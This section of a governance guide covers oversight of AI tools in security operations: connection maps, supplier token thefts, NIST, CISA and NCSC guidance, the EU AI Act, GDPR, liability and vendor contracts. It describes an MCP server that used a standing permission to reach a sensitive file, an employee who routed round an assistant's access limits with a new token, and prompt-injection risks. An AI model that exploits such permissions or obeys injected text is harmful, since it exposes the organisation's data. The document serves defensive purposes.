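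The map should also record each MCP server's address, protocol version and any lasting permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that the vendor Ox Security examined 5,095 server hostnames and found that more than 2% no longer led anywhere. Some of those were for sale, so an attacker could buy one and impersonate the missing server. In another test, a user gave a malicious server permanent permission to read a harmless file, and the server then obtained a sensitive file without asking again. Anthropic, whose programming agent was involved, said the permission worked as documented.

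A map of what an AI assistant can access can go out of date within hours if an employee adds a new connection. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an employee whose AI assistant could not read internal documents through the company's approved MCP link. The employee asked whether a new access token would work instead, and it did. The approved link was still restricted, but the token gave the assistant another route to the same documents.

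Teams should therefore update the map and repeat the search for dangerous paths whenever somebody adds a token, plugin or agent, or gives an existing one more access. A new link that is harmless on its own can complete a dangerous path. Each link needs a named owner who can explain its purpose, knows how to disable it and renews it by a fixed date. If nobody renews it, the team disables it. Reviewing 60 links at ten minutes each takes ten hours, which is manageable once a quarter.

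The owner should practise cutting the link before an emergency to find out what else it disrupts. Revoking a token may also stop a nightly report or leave tickets without updates.

### What the map cannot show

A customer's map of its connected products normally leaves out the supplier's internal systems, and no customer could have mapped Salesloft's. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens also had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

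It is unclear how the breach at Klue began. Klue says the attacker used a stolen access token for its code store, and that investigators could not establish how the attacker got it. Huntress instead blamed a dormant credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*. Giving such a credential an owner and an expiry date might have led to its removal, but only Klue could have done that.

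Customers can ask suppliers which companies they pass data to and how they protect tokens, but can rarely verify the answers. The map also leaves out people who copy text between products by hand.

Because a customer cannot see how well a supplier protects its tokens, Okta advises assuming that attackers will eventually steal some. One defence is to restrict the network addresses from which a token works. Another is to tie the token to a secret key that stays with the program it was issued to, so that a copied token is useless by itself. Both products have to support this second defence, and it fails if the attacker controls the supplier's own program. The remaining protection is to give the supplier less access.

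## What do official guidance and law require, and who answers for a mistake?

None of the main official texts in the US, the UK and the EU requires a person to check every recommendation from an ordinary security tool. Most of the guidance is voluntary, and the strictest rules in the EU AI Act don't cover most security tools. Data protection law is binding and already covers many of the logs these tools read. When a recommendation is wrong, the organisation that followed it usually has to answer to the people harmed.

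### NIST's draft profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a Cybersecurity Framework, a list of 106 outcomes that organisations can use to plan their defences. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) add advice on AI to these outcomes, with a separate column for AI used in cyber defence. They also propose a high, moderate or foundational priority for each outcome.

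NIST's profile, IR 8596, is a preliminary draft from 16 December 2025. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST is reviewing them, according to its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*. The "SI" in the name follows an order of 29 September for federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies.

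The profile is voluntary, but KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they judge whether a company took enough care.

Megas and colleagues give high priority to a policy under which people look for false positives and false negatives before anyone makes a risk decision. They also want people to validate incident reports and to compare the AI's estimate of an attack's extent with the underlying facts. They don't specify in any of these entries which closures to review, or how many.

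They suggest confidence thresholds to show when an output is reliable enough to act on. These offer little protection if the confidence score comes from the model itself, as Canale's test showed. They also suggest measuring how often people override the AI. The override rate is useful only alongside planted cases, because a low rate could mean either that the tool is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive.

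On data access, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its role requires, and the organisation should review those permissions periodically. The inventory should list models, agents, keys and data, with their integrations and permissions. Under a separate entry, the organisation should also record the paths data takes to and from AI systems. Together, these would give a team most of what it needs to map connections. All three are only moderate priorities, which seems low given the token thefts of 2025 and 2026.

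### Advice on agents and prompt injection

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically about AI agents. The guidance creates no legal duties.

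TechInformed reports that the agencies warn against giving agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data and expand an agent's autonomy later. This advice is hard for a security team to follow because nearly everything a SOC agent reads is sensitive. A team could come close by first giving the agent read-only access to one kind of log and having people triage the same alerts.

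TinyFish quotes the guidance as favouring "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until methods for evaluating agents mature. That supports requiring human approval for actions that are hard to undo. According to Reed Smith, the guidance describes each agent as having its own language model, input, tools, permissions, outside data sources, memory and output. These would make good columns for an inventory of agents.

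In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post called *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers can largely prevent SQL injection by keeping database commands separate from data. Language models have no such separation, so the NCSC warns that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. It advises them to limit the consequences with safeguards that do not depend on the model.

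One of these safeguards is that a model reading an outsider's text should have no more privileges than that outsider. Taken literally, this would stop an agent investigating a phishing email from searching sign-in logs, since the email's sender could not search them. A team could work around this by having one model extract a fixed set of facts from the email, such as the sender's address, and having ordinary software look them up.

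The NCSC also recommends logging a model's inputs, outputs and calls to other tools, because failed calls may be the first sign of an attacker experimenting. The post is not binding, and it is more about design than human approval or inventories. But a team cannot limit a model's privileges without knowing which tools it can use.

### How the EU AI Act treats security tools

The EU AI Act is binding and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety laws regulate, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

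Under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, even if they protect a power company's network. The recital's examples of safety components are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Most SOC assistants therefore fall outside this category.

The exclusion appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but is not itself a rule. The word "solely" also limits the exclusion to systems with one purpose, so it would not cover a system that detects intruders and also shuts down an overheating turbine.

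Annex III also covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A tool that detects stolen accounts probably isn't covered, but one that scores employees on how likely they are to leak data may be. An organisation that repurposes an ordinary security tool for a high-risk use can take on the provider's legal duties.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

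- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 requires human approval only for matches from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, and two people must confirm those matches. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

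According to the National Law Review, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Even then, a typical triage assistant will not have to meet them, though a team could still use Article 14 as a checklist.

### When logs count as personal data

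The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a log with information about an identifiable person. An entry such as "j.smith failed to log in from 203.0.113.7" is personal data, unlike "Server 12's disk is 91% full". The network address alone can be personal data. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a visitor's changing address is personal data for a website operator with legal means of identifying the visitor. UK law is very similar. A team should assume that the law covers its sign-in, email and web logs.

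Sending such a log to an AI vendor is a form of processing under the GDPR. The regulation accepts network security as a legitimate reason for processing data, as long as the processing is necessary and proportionate. The organisation must still:

- send no more than the task needs
- sign a contract that restricts the vendor to its instructions and requires the vendor to delete or return the data at the end
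- follow extra rules if the data leaves the European Economic Area

A vendor that trains models on the logs for its own purposes needs its own legal basis for doing so.

Data protection law can still cover a log after names are replaced with stand-ins. An organisation that can match "user-17" to an employee still holds personal data. Under a September 2025 Court of Justice ruling, the vendor holds personal data only if it could realistically identify the employee. The law also applies if the organisation runs the model locally.

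The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Isolating a laptop for an hour is unlikely to qualify, but automatically suspending an employee probably would.

### Who answers when a recommendation is wrong

If an analyst accepts an AI assistant's "benign" verdict and an intruder then steals customers' data, customers and regulators will usually pursue the organisation first. The GDPR requires the organisation to protect personal data appropriately, even if it hires a vendor. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach does not by itself prove that the protection was inadequate. But the organisation has to show that its protection was adequate, which is difficult without records of its security measures.

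A company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800.

Managers can also be responsible. The EU's NIS2 directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. It requires their senior management to approve and oversee cybersecurity measures, and allows countries to hold those managers liable for violations. They might have to defend a decision such as letting an AI agent close alerts without measuring how many attacks it misses.

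An analyst who makes an honest mistake would normally face consequences only at work, such as retraining or discipline, but hiding a mistake can lead to criminal charges. In 2022 a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of crimes related to concealing a breach.

The vendor's responsibility depends mostly on the contract, which often caps what the vendor must pay. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited CrowdStrike's liability to less than $10 million. New EU product liability rules will cover software, including AI, that goes on sale from 9 December 2026. They compensate individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, but don't cover a company's business losses.

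### What a named approver adds

Megas and colleagues want a person to be responsible for each AI system's actions, and want organisations to identify the leaders who approve and oversee AI-driven defence. Both are high priorities. Organisations should settle who can authorise an action before an attack begins, because there is no time to argue about it during one. Naming an approver does this, and also gives investigators someone to ask for reasons. If nobody is named, several people may each assume that somebody else checked.

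The main objection is that a reviewer can get the blame without having any real control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An analyst who has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, which is less time than analysts in Bono's trial spent on a malicious email.

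The objection is a good reason to change the approver's working conditions, but a weak reason to have no approver. The organisation could name two accountable people. The approver would answer for individual decisions if they had enough time, the raw evidence and the authority to refuse. The manager who set the workload and the tool's permissions would answer for those choices. If the approver lacked time or evidence, most of the responsibility would fall on the manager.

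### Records for reconstructing a decision

In the earlier example, the analyst discovered that a 38 GB transfer was not a backup. Suppose the analyst had instead accepted the assistant's verdict, and the company had discovered the theft eight months later. Some details are invented for this version of the case. The company would need the following records to work out what went wrong.

| Record | What it shows in this case |
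|---|---|
| The alert and original log entries | The data went to a company that the organisation does not use |
| The model's version, instructions and permissions | The assistant could read the sign-in logs |
| Every search, with its range and results | It searched only one server's logs, for one hour |
| The verdict, and what the analyst saw | "Benign", with a summary that mentioned only "cloud storage" |
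| The approver's name, reason and time spent | The analyst closed the alert after 20 seconds and gave no reason |
| The approver's workload | Another 140 alerts were waiting |
| Actions taken, and who authorised them | None, apart from closing the alert |
| Later corrections | Nobody reopened the case for eight months |

The assistant's search was too narrow, and the analyst did not check it. But alerts were waiting, so the manager had probably not allowed enough time for checking. If the assistant had been unable to read the sign-in logs, whoever set its permissions would share the responsibility.

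The company could not replace these records by running the model again, because the model might give a different answer or the vendor might have retired it. Megas and colleagues recommend preserving an AI system's inputs, outputs and chain of decisions, and logging changes to the model and its settings. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring also advises organisations to build "defensible records" of how they reduce risk.

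Eight months is longer than Microsoft keeps audit logs by default, and longer than the six months the AI Act will require of users of high-risk systems. A year would be a safer minimum for decision records. However, the GDPR does not allow organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it. A team could delete full prompts sooner and keep a shorter record of each decision, but it would lose some evidence.

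NIST plans to update its incident response guidance to cover AI and may also update its log management guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the workshop behind the plan said responders need clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence.

### Questions for the vendor contract

The vendor may hold much of this evidence, so the organisation should agree on access before it signs. Megas and colleagues recommend requiring vendors to disclose the scope of their models and data, and to provide support during incidents. The contract should answer at least these questions:

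1. What data does the vendor receive, where does it keep the data and for how long, and who can read it?
2. Can the vendor use the data to train models or for any other purpose of its own?
3. Which other companies receive the data or hold tokens for the customer's systems?
4. How does the vendor measure missed attacks, and can the customer test the tool with planted cases and hostile text?
5. How much notice does the vendor give before it changes the model, and can the customer test the new version first?
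6. How quickly must the vendor report a breach, or a fault that caused wrong verdicts?
7. Which logs will the vendor provide after an incident, and how soon?
8. Who pays for a missed attack or a wrongly isolated server, and up to what amount?
9. When the contract ends, how will the vendor prove that it has deleted the data, including copies in search indexes, and revoked its tokens?

A small customer may not be able to change a large vendor's standard terms, but it can use the vendor's answers to decide how much access to give the tool. For example, if a vendor will not provide records of its agent's searches, the customer should not let that agent close alerts by itself.
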